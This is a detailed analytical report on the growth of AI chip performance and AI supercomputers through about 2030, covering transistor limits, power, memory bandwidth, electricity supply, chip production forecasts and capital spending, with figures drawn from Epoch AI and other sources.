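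Peak speed can also be a poor measure of how much AI the world can run. Epoch AI measured capacity for running AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, using an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. This capacity grew 4.6-fold in one year, while peak 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold.

The largest site and the world total have grown at broadly similar rates since early 2025. At that time, Colossus supplied about a sixth of the performance in Pilz and colleagues' dataset. Given their estimate of how much of the world's capacity the dataset covers, this implies that Colossus had 2–3% of the world total. Epoch AI estimates that 20.2 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025. If that total grew 2.6-fold a year, it would reach nearly 50 million by late November 2026, and Colossus 2 would have about 3% of it.

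## Whether chips can keep improving at this rate

Chips are still far from their physical limits, but some of the methods that made recent GPUs faster are nearly exhausted, and others raise the cost and power of each GPU. Dense 16-bit speed rose 4.0-fold between the H100 in 2022 and Rubin in 2026. The number of transistors rose slightly more, from 80 billion (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023, *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*) to 336 billion (Tom's Hardware, *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*), so Rubin gets no more 16-bit speed from each transistor than the H100 did. One doubling of the transistor count came from putting two pieces of silicon in the package, and the other from packing transistors more tightly on each piece.

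### Smaller transistors

Smaller transistors take less energy to switch, and more of them fit on a chip. Manufacturers name each generation after a length, but the name no longer matches any single dimension. On a "3 nm" chip (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre), the gates that switch the transistors on and off repeat every 48 nm. Ho and colleagues cite an industry forecast, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), in which this spacing falls only to 38 nm by 2037. If spacing shrank by the same proportion in both directions, a chip could hold 1.6 times as many transistors, which is less than the doubling expected every two years under Moore's law.

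Transistors on real chips are further apart than this. The H100 has one transistor per 10,000 square nanometres, as in a grid with transistors 100 nm apart. If each of Rubin's two dies is about as large as the H100's, its transistors are about 70 nm apart, and density has taken roughly three and a half years to double. Better layouts could raise density further even if gates stopped shrinking, although wiring and memory cells also need room.

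The size of atoms ultimately limits how small transistors can get. Epoch AI's 2022 study *Predicting GPU Performance* collects published estimates of the minimum size of a transistor's key parts, most of them between 0.7 and 3 nm. The structure of a silicon crystal repeats about every 0.5 nm, so these parts would be only a few atoms wide. At that size, electrons tunnel through barriers that should stop them. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* explains that smaller transistors also need less energy to flip, which makes errors caused by heat more likely.

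The 2022 edition of the IRDS forecast that the shrinking of printed features would "slow down and saturate around 2028". Judging by the figures for the H100 and Rubin, transistor density is already growing much more slowly than Moore's law predicts.

### Larger chips, more silicon and more power

Chipmakers print circuits by projecting a pattern onto a silicon wafer, and one exposure covers at most 858 square millimetres. The die in Nvidia's H100 measures 814 square millimetres, so a single die can grow by only about 5%. Larger dies contain more manufacturing defects, so Nvidia builds in spare cores to avoid discarding most of the dies. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the full H100 design has 18,432 general-purpose FP32 cores, while the versions on sale have 16,896 or 14,592.

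Joining several dies in one package, as Nvidia does in Blackwell and Rubin, gets around the exposure limit. Nvidia also sold boards with two GPU dies in the 2010s, but the connection between them was much slower.

According to Wccftech, Nvidia's March 2025 roadmap gives the next version, Rubin Ultra, four dies and a planned FP4 speed of 100 petaFLOP/s with sparsity, compared with 50 for Rubin's two dies. Speed per die would stay at 25 petaFLOP/s, so all of the planned gain would come from adding silicon. This does little for performance per dollar, because a package with twice as much silicon costs roughly twice as much to make. Epoch AI made the same point in 2022 when it left growth in chip size out of its projection.

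Higher power lets a chip run more circuits at once or run them faster. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, the power rating of each year's best GPU grew by 8.6% a year, doubling every 8.5 years. Power ratings across all datacenter GPUs grew by only 4.6% a year, partly because standard expansion cards can draw no more than about 300 watts.

Rubin broke with this gradual trend. It draws about 1,800 watts, according to mirrorfrog's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Platform Deep Dive*, compared with 1,100 for the B300 a year earlier. An unofficial NVIDIA specification list also includes a faster setting that draws 2,300 watts. Both Rubin figures come from weak sources, but they fit NVIDIA's own estimate that a 100-megawatt site can hold 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or 2,500 watts per GPU including its share of the processors, networking and cooling.

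Measured against its power use, Rubin's 16-bit speed has improved little:

| Dense speed per watt | H100 (700 W) | Rubin (1,800–2,300 W) | Gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.4 TFLOP/s | 1.7–2.2 TFLOP/s | 1.2- to 1.6-fold | 6–13 years |
| 8-bit | 2.8 TFLOP/s | 7.6–9.7 TFLOP/s | 2.7- to 3.4-fold | 2.2–2.7 years |

The ranges reflect uncertainty about which power setting Rubin needs to reach its peak speed. By comparison, Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit speed per watt doubled every 1.6 years among the best GPUs from 2007 to 2025, a period that includes the introduction of tensor cores. Epoch AI found in 2023 that FP32 speed per watt doubled every three years on AI chips.

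Cooling will make further increases in power harder. The H100 produces about 0.9 watts of heat per square millimetre of silicon, and Rubin about 1.1 to 1.4. Liquid cooling can remove more heat than air cooling, so heat is not yet a fixed limit, but liquid cooling adds to the cost of every rack.

### Specialised units and shorter formats

Specialised circuits such as tensor cores cut the overhead of each instruction, and designers can use the saved energy to run many more circuits in parallel. In a keynote, Dally gave the example of a chip that compares gene sequences. Specialisation made each unit 37 times as fast, and running 4,096 units in parallel raised the total speedup to about 150,000-fold.

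Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, tried to measure how much specialised chips owe to clever design and how much to better transistors. They used datasheets for 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs to model what a chip could do given its manufacturing process, size, clock speed and power limit. They then calculated

$$\text{specialisation return} = \frac{\text{total improvement}}{\text{improvement expected from the hardware budget}}$$

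Chips for mining Bitcoin improved 510-fold per unit of area, but the model attributed a 307-fold gain to transistors. The remaining gain, called the specialisation return, was only 1.7-fold. Among GPUs released from 2011 to 2017, frame rates in five gaming tests rose 4.2- to 5.9-fold, with specialisation returns between 0.95 and 1.44. Better design therefore added at most 44%, and in one test newer GPUs used their hardware slightly less effectively than older ones.

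Fuchs and Wentzlaff concluded that specialisation would stop delivering large gains soon after transistors stopped improving. They projected a further 1.4- to 2.5-fold gain for GPU graphics and 2.1- to 3.4-fold for neural networks on reprogrammable chips. These limits assumed that 5 nm would be the last manufacturing generation, but Rubin uses a 3 nm process. The neural network projection also relied on only four years of data from a young field, and they wrote in Computer Architecture Today that returns from specialisation were still improving there.

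They argue more broadly that each optimisation works only once, because a designer cannot remove the same unnecessary step twice. Nvidia's recent chips partly support this. From the H100 to Rubin, speed per transistor fell by about 4% at 16 bits but doubled at 8 bits. Designers seem to have found most of the easy improvements for 16-bit arithmetic, while shorter formats still offered some.

Ho and colleagues' figures suggest that better design could cut the number of transistors used for 16-bit arithmetic by at most about tenfold. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it can perform per clock tick. Even if only a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic, that third is still roughly ten times the 4,800 or so that a bare multiplier needs. Tenfold is a generous upper bound because a working chip also needs transistors for memory, control and moving data.

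Number formats can be halved only twice more before each number is a single bit. Nvidia's fastest format has gone from 32 bits to 4 since 2016, in three halvings, and the next step, a 2-bit number, can take only four values. If each halving doubled speed, as it usually has, the remaining gain would be at most fourfold, and only for models that still worked at such low precision. Rubin's large gains at 8 and 4 bits came from devoting more circuitry to existing formats, which can continue only while there is circuitry to take from other uses.

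### Epoch AI's projection for the 2030s

Epoch AI's 2022 study tried to date the end of progress in GPU speed. It covered FP32 arithmetic on general-purpose units and left out tensor cores. Using the same 1,948 GPUs as its 2023 hardware study, it found that two features explained 95% of the variation in log speed: the number of cores, $C$, and the process size, $s$, which is the length in the manufacturer's name for the process, in nanometres. The fitted equation is

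$$\log_{10}(\text{FLOP/s}) = 10.07 + 0.92\,\log_{10} C - 0.40\,\log_{10} s$$

The equation gives 5.2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s for the H100, which has 16,896 cores and a nominal 4 nm process. This is about a quarter below the actual 6.7 × 10¹³. The number of cores doubled every 2.7 years and process size halved every 4.8 years. At those rates, the equation implies that speed doubles every 2.4 years.

The model extends these trends until they meet two limits:

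1. Transistors stop shrinking when process size reaches a minimum. Epoch AI treated about 0.7 nm as a hard floor and considered most values up to 3 nm possible.
2. Designers can then add cores only by using fewer transistors for each one. This stops at a minimum that Epoch AI based on past GPUs, which had at least 600,000 transistors per core.

In the model, speed stays flat after the second limit. Epoch AI ran it 1,000 times with different limits and growth rates. For the fastest GPUs, the median dates were 2030 for the first limit and 2033 for the second. The final plateau began between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

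Chips reached the bottom of that range early. In Epoch AI's hardware list, the Chinese BR100 of 2022 has an FP32 speed of 2.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and AMD's MI300X of 2023 has 1.6 × 10¹⁴. This is consistent with the projection, which allowed a tenfold range and several more years of growth. But FP32 speed has barely changed since then. AMD's MI325X of 2024 matched the MI300X, and Rubin reaches only 1.3 × 10¹⁴. If speed had doubled every 2.7 years from the MI300X onward, in line with the trend Epoch AI found for top GPUs, the best chips of mid-2026 would have reached about 3 × 10¹⁴.

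FP32 speed stalled because manufacturers put their extra transistors into tensor cores, not because chips reached the predicted plateau. Transistors have kept shrinking since 2023, and the H100 has 4.7 million of them per core, far above the minimum. With tensor cores, Rubin reaches 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16 bits, four times the top of the projected range. This doesn't contradict the study, which explicitly excluded tensor cores, but it does mean that a limit on ordinary FP32 speed is a very poor guide to the future of AI chips.

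The projection has two other weaknesses. It applies an atomic limit to process names, which can keep getting smaller even if real dimensions hardly change. Epoch AI defended this by showing that the names had closely tracked the smallest part of a transistor, but it had few data points for the newest designs. The projection also leaves out stacked chips, although AMD's MI300X already places its computing dies on top of other dies.

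### The energy limit

Ho and colleagues asked how many operations per joule ordinary chips could ever perform. Their limit covers CMOS, the transistor technology in almost all current processors. They added up two main costs, switching the transistors and charging the wires between them:

$$E = Q\,N_T + C_L\,L\,N_W V^2$$

Here $E$ is the energy for one operation, $Q$ is the energy lost each time a transistor switches, and $N_T$ is the number of transistors that switch. $C_L$ is the wires' capacitance per metre (how much charge each metre holds at a given voltage), $L$ is their average length, $N_W$ is the number of wires that charge up, and $V$ is the voltage.

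The minimum for $Q$ is based on Landauer's principle that erasing one bit must release a small amount of heat. Reliable switching needs roughly 10 to 100 times that much energy. The researchers assumed that a 4-bit operation requires between 30 and 3,000 transistors to switch.

Lowering the voltage is one of the most promising ways to save energy, because the energy needed to charge wires rises with the square of the voltage. Chips now run at about 0.7 volts. One group of studies found that energy use is lowest near 0.2 volts, which would cut the energy for charging wires 12-fold. Another estimate puts the practical minimum at 0.5 volts, which would only halve it. Shorter wires would also save energy, as would lower capacitance per metre, but capacitance per metre has stayed about the same since 2007, and the IRDS expects no improvement for another 15 years.

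Ho and colleagues drew many combinations of values from their ranges and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. To compare this estimate with the H100, they assumed that a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. On that basis, the limit is about 200 times the H100's efficiency. The standard deviation is a factor of five, so a gain of 40-fold or 1,000-fold would not be surprising either.

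Rubin's efficiency is still 130 to 170 times below the central estimate of the limit at 16 bits, and 240 to 310 times below it at 4 bits. The gap is wider at 4 bits because the 16-fold conversion is theoretical, and real chips gain less from shorter numbers. If efficiency doubled every 2.7 to 3 years, the rates that Ho and colleagues and Epoch AI cite for recent decades, chips would reach the 16-bit limit in the second half of the 2040s. A limit five times lower or higher would move that date by only six or seven years.

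The energy limit is therefore a weak reason to expect a slowdown before 2035. It matters more for how cheap computing can become. Ho and colleagues estimated that running an H100 for five years cost about $3,000 in electricity, a tenth of the chip's 2023 price. If an equally fast chip cost a tenth as much but used the same energy, electricity would cost as much as the hardware, and further price cuts would save buyers much less.

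Different technology could exceed this limit. Present circuits turn nearly all the energy stored in a transistor into heat each time it switches. Reversible circuits would recover part of that energy but require a substantial redesign. Ho and colleagues left them out of their analysis, along with optical connections and chips that calculate inside their memory.

### Memory

Faster arithmetic helps only if numbers arrive from memory in time. Estimates of how fast memory improves vary with the choice of chips:

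| Chips studied | Bandwidth doubles every | Capacity doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, best Nvidia GPU each year | 2.7 years | 2.7 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, all Nvidia datacenter GPUs | 3.4 years | 3.3 years |
| Epoch AI, general GPUs | 3.6 years | 3.0 years |
| Epoch AI, AI chips | 4.1 years | 4.0 years |

Both studies found that arithmetic speed grew faster than memory bandwidth. Among Nvidia's best GPUs, 16-bit speed per unit of bandwidth rose by 30% a year from 2007 to 2025. Engineers call the resulting bottleneck the memory wall.

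A chip's speed divided by its bandwidth is the number of operations it must perform on each byte it reads to run at full speed. The last column below shows operations per number instead of per byte, because shorter numbers also take less time to read. It uses the shortest floating-point format that each chip's tensor cores support.

| GPU | Bandwidth (TB/s) | 16-bit operations per byte | Shortest format | Operations per number |
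|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 0.9 | 140 | FP16 | 280 |
| A100 (80 GB) | 2.0 | 150 | FP16 | 310 |
| H100 | 3.35 | 300 | FP8 | 600 |
| B200 | 8.0 | 280 | FP4 | 560 |
| Rubin | 19.2 | 210 | FP4 | 910 |

The ratio of 16-bit speed to memory bandwidth doubled between the V100 and the H100 and has since fallen by about 30%. From the H100 to Rubin, 16-bit speed rose 4.0-fold, while bandwidth rose 5.7-fold, doubling every year and a half. The longer-term doubling times of 2.7 to 4 years therefore understate recent progress. NVIDIA now specifies a bandwidth of 19.2 TB/s for Rubin, down from the 22 TB/s that Tom's Hardware listed earlier.

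The gap between computing speed and memory bandwidth is still growing for buyers who use each chip's shortest number format. To run at full speed, Rubin must perform 910 operations on each 4-bit number it reads from memory, about 60% more than the B200, because 4-bit speed rose by more than memory bandwidth, which increased 2.4-fold.

How much this matters depends on the task. Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices takes $2n^3$ operations. With 16-bit numbers, the chip must read both matrices and write the result, moving at least $6n^2$ bytes, so it performs up to $n/3$ operations per byte. Rubin can compute at full speed at 16 bits when $n$ is above about 630. AI training uses matrices much larger than this. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that reading time becomes negligible at around 10 million entries in total.

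Generating text depends more on memory speed. For each new token, the chip performs only two operations with each weight it reads, though it can reuse the weight when generating text for many users at once. In FP4, Rubin would need to process about 455 tokens at once to use its full arithmetic speed, compared with about 280 for the B200. With a single user, it would use roughly 0.2% of that speed. Companies with many customers can form groups this large, but waiting to fill them slows replies, and each user's conversation takes up memory.

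Memory capacity has improved less than bandwidth in the latest generation. Del Sozzo and colleagues list 270 GB for the B300. Rubin has 288 GB, only 7% more, while its dense FP4 speed is 2.6 times as high. Nvidia promised 1 TB for Rubin Ultra in its 2025 roadmap, but that memory would be shared among twice as many dies.

### The case for continued growth

Predictions that chips would stop improving have a poor record. Veedrac (2021), in *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress*, repeats a joke that the number of people predicting the death of Moore's law doubles every two years. In the early 2000s, the industry expected in its roadmap that leakage, the current that escapes through transistors even when they are off, would account for most of a processor's power by the end of the decade. Manufacturers then adopted FinFETs, transistors with a raised fin that the gate surrounds on three sides,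 which leak far less. Ho and colleagues cite a 2014 finding that leakage caused less than 2% of a processor's energy use. Manufacturers have also moved past 5 nm, which Fuchs and Wentzlaff treated as the last generation.

Chipmakers have run into other predicted limits. Dennard scaling failed in the mid-2000s, and clock speeds levelled off soon afterwards. Single dies have also nearly reached the largest area that one exposure can print. In each case manufacturers found another way to raise speed, first with parallel cores and later with specialised units and several dies per package, but part of the gain now comes from silicon and electricity that buyers must pay for. The IRDS and Epoch AI dated the limits on transistor size to about 2028 and 2030, which are still ahead, and chips remain more than a hundredfold short of the energy limit. The past record is a good reason to doubt any exact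 date for the end of progress, but a weaker reason to expect the same growth rate, because each workaround had its own pace and cost.

Manufacturers' plans give more specific evidence for the next few years. In March 2025 Nvidia promised that Rubin would arrive in the second half of 2026 with 50 petaFLOP/s in FP4 and 288 GB of memory, and Rubin's current specifications match both figures. Nvidia plans to follow it with Rubin Ultra in 2027 and the new Feynman generation in 2028. Intel projected in 2022 that chips would reach 10¹⁵ operations per second around 2030. Tensor cores have already passed that speed at 16 bits.

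These plans make it likely that the speed of what Nvidia sells as a GPU will keep rising quickly until at least 2027. They are poor evidence about performance per die or per dollar, because Rubin Ultra's planned gain comes entirely from extra silicon. Doubling speed again by the same method would take eight large dies, and the next doubling would take sixteen, with each package needing correspondingly more power and memory.

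Stacking dies could add transistors without making the package wider. It also shortens the wires between circuits, which saves energy. Veedrac estimated that transistor density could still rise 20- to 100-fold, though the higher figure depends on successful stacking. A 20-fold gain is 4.3 doublings, or about 15 years at the pace of progress from the H100 to Rubin.

The main obstacle to stacking computing layers is heat. Two layers, each using as much power as one of Rubin's dies, would produce 2.2 to 2.8 watts per square millimetre, and heat from the lower layer would have to pass through the upper one. Unless energy efficiency also improves, stacking therefore works best for memory and low-power circuits.

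Designers can also treat a whole rack as the computer. In Nvidia's current rack, fast links let 72 Rubin GPUs behave as a single accelerator with 20.7 TB of memory. An AI model with 10 trillion weights would take up about 5.6 TB in Nvidia's 4-bit format, which is the memory of nearly 20 GPUs, or about a quarter of the rack's total. Nvidia argues that performance in production depends on the whole system and cannot be judged from separate components.

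Nvidia estimates that the rack produces up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as its GB200 predecessor on one large language model. FP4 speed per GPU rose only 3.5-fold without sparsity, and each GPU uses more power, so most of a tenfold gain would have to come from memory, networking and software. Nvidia's figure is a projection for a favourable task, but SemiAnalysis also measured gains far larger than the rise in peak speed when it tested the GB300 rack.

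For training, Nvidia expects a smaller benefit. It projects that training a very large model in one month would take a quarter as many Rubin GPUs as GB200s, a gain only slightly larger than the 3.5-fold rise in FP4 speed. Links between chips may also limit later gains. A Rubin GPU's 8-bit speed is 8.8 times that of an H100, but it can exchange only 3.3 times as much data with other GPUs, or 3 TB per second. Rack design can recover performance previously lost to slow connections, but once the chips are fully busy, further progress again depends on faster chips or more of them.

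## Whether AI supercomputers can keep growing at this rate

Leading AI supercomputers can keep doubling in speed every nine months only if their owners roughly double the money and electricity they put into record systems each year. They have done so through late 2026, and planned sites would nearly sustain the trend until mid-2028. If the trend continued after that, the industry's total spending would soon become very large relative to the economy. If spending per system stopped rising, speed would double only about every two and a half years.

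### What each doubling requires

Better chips supply less than half of the growth. The 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best GPUs has doubled about every 1.8 years since 2017, so a nine-month doubling also takes many more chips, and each one costs money and uses electricity. Pilz and colleagues measured both for systems that ranked in the world's top ten when they opened:

| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | Growth per year | 90% interval | Doubling time |
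|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 2.5-fold | 2.4–2.7 | 9 months |
| Power | 2.0-fold | 1.6–2.2 | 12 months |
| Hardware cost, after inflation | 1.9-fold | 1.8–2.1 | 13 months |
| Speed per watt | 1.34-fold | 1.25–1.43 | 2.4 years |

A system's speed is its power multiplied by its speed per watt. Since speed grew 2.5-fold a year and speed per watt grew 1.34-fold, power should have grown by 2.5 / 1.34, or about 1.87-fold a year. The measured rate is slightly higher, but its interval includes 1.87. The rates need not multiply exactly because the researchers fitted each trend separately and estimated the power of many systems from their chips.

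The same division for cost, 2.5 / 1.9, gives about 1.32, so each dollar bought about 32% more speed every year. This is close to the growth in performance per dollar that Epoch AI reports for leading chips. Efficiency gains also came almost entirely from new chips. Data centres already lost little power to cooling and voltage conversion, and reducing those losses added less than 5% a year.

### The projection for June 2030

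Pilz and colleagues extended these trends from Colossus, the largest system of March 2025:

| | Colossus, March 2025 | June 2026 | June 2028 | June 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed (FLOP/s) | 2 × 10²⁰ | 5 × 10²⁰ | 3 × 10²¹ | 2 × 10²² |
| Chips | 200,000 | 300,000 | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Hardware cost | $7 billion | $14 billion | $50 billion | $200 billion |
| Power | 0.3 GW | 0.6 GW | 2 GW | 9 GW |

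The cost excludes the building and its electrical equipment, which would add about $90 billion in 2030. The power figure of 9 gigawatts (GW) corresponds to doubling every 13 months. This is a little slower than the published growth rate of doubling every year, which would give about 11 GW starting from 300 megawatts.

The projection requires fairly little improvement in chips. Dividing 2 × 10²² FLOP/s among two million chips gives 10 petaFLOP/s each, 2.5 times the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's Rubin. Chips would reach that by mid-2030 if their speed doubled every three years from Rubin's level. The projected system would also deliver 2.2 TFLOP/s per watt, compared with 1.6 for the 100-megawatt Rubin site that Nvidia describes.

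Pilz and colleagues thought the industry could probably supply the chips and the money. They expected power to be the main constraint, because 9 GW is the output of about nine nuclear reactors and no industrial site uses that much. Permits, electrical equipment and local opposition could delay a site of that size.

The first date in the table has passed, and the projection for it was too low. The largest site, Meta's Prometheus, had the capacity of 760,000 H100s by then, compared with a projected 500,000. Part of the gap comes from rounding.

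### Electricity

Owners have found electricity faster than the trend required. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the record for power at a single site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or 2.3-fold a year. Its figures count IT power, which is the power available to the computing hardware and excludes cooling. By that measure, the largest site in November was New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, at 1,037 megawatts. Adding the 20% that Epoch AI usually assumes for cooling and other losses at Amazon sites would bring its total to about 1.2 GW. The trend from Colossus gives 0.9 to 1.0 GW for the same date.

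New Carlisle has more power than Colossus 2, which had 946 megawatts, but only a little more than half as much computing capacity. Efficiency varies enough between sites that different owners can hold the power and computing records. The computing record has doubled every seven months, so computing per watt at the record-holding sites has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year, slightly faster than in the older data.

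The largest sites planned so far, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), are:

| Site | IT power in November 2026 (MW) | Planned IT power (MW) | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | below 824 | 2,263 | 2028 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | 1,037 | 1,925 | 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico (OpenAI) | below 824 | 1,750 | 2028 |
| Hyperion (Meta) | below 824 | 1,632 | 2028 |
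| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 946 | 1,531 | 2027 |

Epoch AI expects Fairwater Wisconsin to be complete in the second quarter of 2028. Growth from 1,037 to 2,263 megawatts by then would mean doubling about every 16 months, much slower than the recent doubling time of ten months. Companies may still announce larger sites, but the biggest projects take nearly two years to build, which leaves limited time for a new one to open by mid-2028.

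Slower growth in power would only slightly slow growth in computing if efficiency kept improving. If power grew 1.7-fold a year, as these plans imply, and efficiency grew 1.34- to 1.43-fold, computing would grow about 2.3- to 2.4-fold a year, doubling every nine and a half to ten months.

Delays are a bigger risk to this schedule than a lack of plans. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Fairwater Wisconsin to be fully operational by September 2027, but that date slipped by at least seven months over the following year. The first phase stayed closer to schedule, with Epoch AI forecasting it for March 2026 and its data showing the equivalent of 450,000 H100s there by mid-April. Two other large sites missed their projected capacity for November 2026 by wide margins.

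In June, Epoch AI projected that Hyperion would have 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028. The nine-month doubling trend gives 2.8 million for that date, so Hyperion could open almost four months late and still be on trend.

Rising electricity prices are unlikely to stop construction by themselves. Epoch AI puts the typical capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. At an assumed price of $60 per megawatt-hour, a gigawatt of electricity for a year costs about $0.5 billion, so even doubling the price would add little compared with the cost of building.

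Other electricity customers are affected more. Quartz (2026) reports an estimate that data centres added $9.3 billion to the 2025–2026 cost of reserving generating capacity in PJM, an electricity market stretching from Illinois to North Carolina. Household bills in western Maryland were expected to rise by $18 a month. Virginia now requires large customers to pay for at least 85% of the grid capacity they contract for, whether or not they use it. Such rules discourage speculative projects, but a company that fills its data centre loses little from them.

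### Training across several sites

Pilz and colleagues expected companies to get around the power limit by spreading one training run over several sites. Google reportedly did this for Gemini 1.0, and OpenAI for GPT-4.5. In a common arrangement, each site trains a copy of the model on different data, and the sites regularly combine their changes. No single site then needs all the electricity, but the sites need fast links. For example, changes to a model with a trillion weights take up 2 terabytes at 16 bits per weight, and sending them over a one-terabit-per-second connection would take 16 seconds. Sites can exchange changes less often, but the copies then differ more by the time of each exchange.

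*Data Centers 2026* describes training across buildings and campuses as a growing focus of the industry. It quotes a SemiAnalysis estimate that Google's data centres around Columbus, Ohio, have a combined capacity of more than a gigawatt, about half of it for AI.

Combining sites would allow a larger single training run, but the gain would mostly be one-time. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's data centres together had 3.6 times the capacity of the world's largest site. Even if OpenAI could have stopped serving customers and used all of that capacity for one run, the gain would equal about 17 months of growth at the nine-month doubling rate. After that, the limit would grow only as fast as the company's total capacity.

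That total is growing quickly. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI had 1.9 GW in 2025 and privately forecast a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12 GW, its power would grow 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. If developers shift to many sites, the size of the largest one would become a less reliable measure of how much computation a developer can use.

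### Chip supply and the "AI 2027" forecast

A single record system of two million chips would use between 1% and 27% of the AI chips produced in 2030. This estimate uses the range of 1.3- to 2-fold annual growth in production cited by Pilz and colleagues, which would give 7.4 to 144 million chips that year. Supply matters more for the industry as a whole, because many companies are trying to build large systems at once.

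Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, estimated how fast supply could grow. He wrote the forecast for "AI 2027", a scenario by the AI Futures Project about how advanced AI might develop. He expected world AI computing capacity to grow 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027, which he split into two factors:

$$2.25 \approx 1.35 \times 1.65$$

The first factor is better chips, measured by performance per unit area of silicon so that a chip doesn't count as better just because it is larger. The second is the total area of AI chips that manufacturers produce.

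Dean expected advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, which are both needed after the circuits are printed, to limit production. Advanced packaging joins processors to memory through very dense connections, and TSMC in Taiwan does most of it. High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips, and the Korean company SK Hynix supplies about 60% of it. Capacity for both had grown 2.5-fold in 2024, but suppliers planned growth of only about 1.6-fold a year. Dean thought they would beat those plans and double capacity every year. He then divided by 1.2 because newer packages and taller memory stacks are harder to make, which gives growth of about 1.65-fold a year.

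Most of the forecast's figures for 2025 and 2026 were close or too low:

| | Forecast, April 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| World capacity, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 18 million | 20.2 million |
| World capacity, end of 2026 (H100-equivalents) | 40 million | about 52 million at recent growth |
| Leading company's share, late 2025 | 9% | 8% (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's computing costs, 2025 | $16 billion | about $17 billion (OpenAI) |
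| Leading company's computing costs, 2026 | $40 billion | $50 billion planned (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's revenue, 2026 | $45 billion | at least $50 billion (Anthropic) |
| Rubin's 16-bit speed | 6 petaFLOP/s | 4 petaFLOP/s |

The 20.2 million figure comes from Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center*. The estimate for the end of 2026 assumes that capacity grew 2.6-fold during the year, as it did in the twelve months to November. Anthropic's revenue would reach about $50 billion if its fourth quarter only matched its third. Dean assumed that OpenAI would be the leading company, so Anthropic's revenue shows that one developer could earn this much, but not that Dean picked the right one.

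More chips probably explain most of the extra capacity. Rubin arrived too late to have much effect on the totals, and the Blackwell chips that dominated sales were about as fast as Dean expected. The capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If better chips still account for a factor of 1.35 a year, chip production grew roughly 1.85-fold a year, well above Dean's 1.65. Rubin falls short of the sixfold speedup over the H100 that Dean projected for 16 bits but exceeds that figure at 8 bits, where it is 8.8 times as fast as the H100.

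At 2.6-fold annual growth, the world's computing capacity would reach Dean's 2027 figure of 100 million H100-equivalents around September of that year, a few months early. In 2023, AI chips took up at most 3% of the TSMC production lines that make them, which left plenty of manufacturing capacity to take from phones and other products. Dean calculated that the share would stay below about 40% through 2027 even if AI chip production doubled every year. After 2027, he expected limits on manufacturing capacity to slow growth in AI chip production to about 1.25-fold a year. If chips kept improving at the same rate, total computing capacity would then grow 1.7-fold a year, doubling every 16 months.

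The AI Futures Project has lowered its estimate of worldwide AI computing in 2030. The estimate it made in 2025 was 435 GW, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, and an earlier draft of *Compute Forecast* gives a newer figure of 300 GW. *Compute Forecast* itself expects slower growth because of shortages, mainly of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits. The earlier draft estimates that the world's EUV machines could in theory produce chips for another 780 to 870 GW between 2026 and 2031, so memory and packaging may run short first. Even 300 GW would leave room for the 9 GW system in Pilz and colleagues' projection, which would use 3% of the total, about Colossus 2's current share of world computing capacity.

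### Money

Spending on AI hardware was still doubling every year in late 2026. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data centres, which was 110% more than a year earlier. Nvidia expected revenue of about $130 billion in the following quarter, a 12% increase, compared with 20% the quarter before. At 12% a quarter, revenue would grow 1.6-fold in a year.

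Past predictions of a slowdown have been badly wrong. UKTIN's *Omdia* reports a forecast by the research firm Omdia that growth would slow sharply from 2026 and the market for AI data-centre chips would reach $151 billion in 2029. Nvidia's data-centre business, at its latest rate, sells that much in just over four months, although its sales include networking equipment.

The record systems have also cost more than the trend implied. Epoch AI's estimate of $30 billion in hardware per gigawatt of server power puts Colossus 2 at roughly $28 billion. If costs had grown 1.9-fold a year from the first Colossus, it would have cost about $20 billion. Colossus 2 is about 40% above the cost trend and 47% above the computing trend, which suggests that its owner beat the computing trend mainly by spending more.

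Those who expect a slowdown in AI supercomputer growth argue that spending cannot keep growing much faster than the income that funds it. According to Epoch AI, capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Once spending exceeds cash flow, the companies have to borrow, draw on savings or sell shares to cover the difference.

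National output sets a looser limit, but exponential growth would approach it quickly. Epoch AI estimates that investment in data centres, computing hardware and networking made up 1.4% of US gross domestic product (GDP) in early 2026, twice its earlier share. If this spending grew 1.9-fold a year, like the cost of leading systems, while the economy grew 5% a year before inflation, the share would reach 4.6% in early 2028 and 15% in early 2030. The US could afford one $200 billion supercomputer, but only enormous AI revenue could justify the share of national income needed for a whole industry to grow at this pace.

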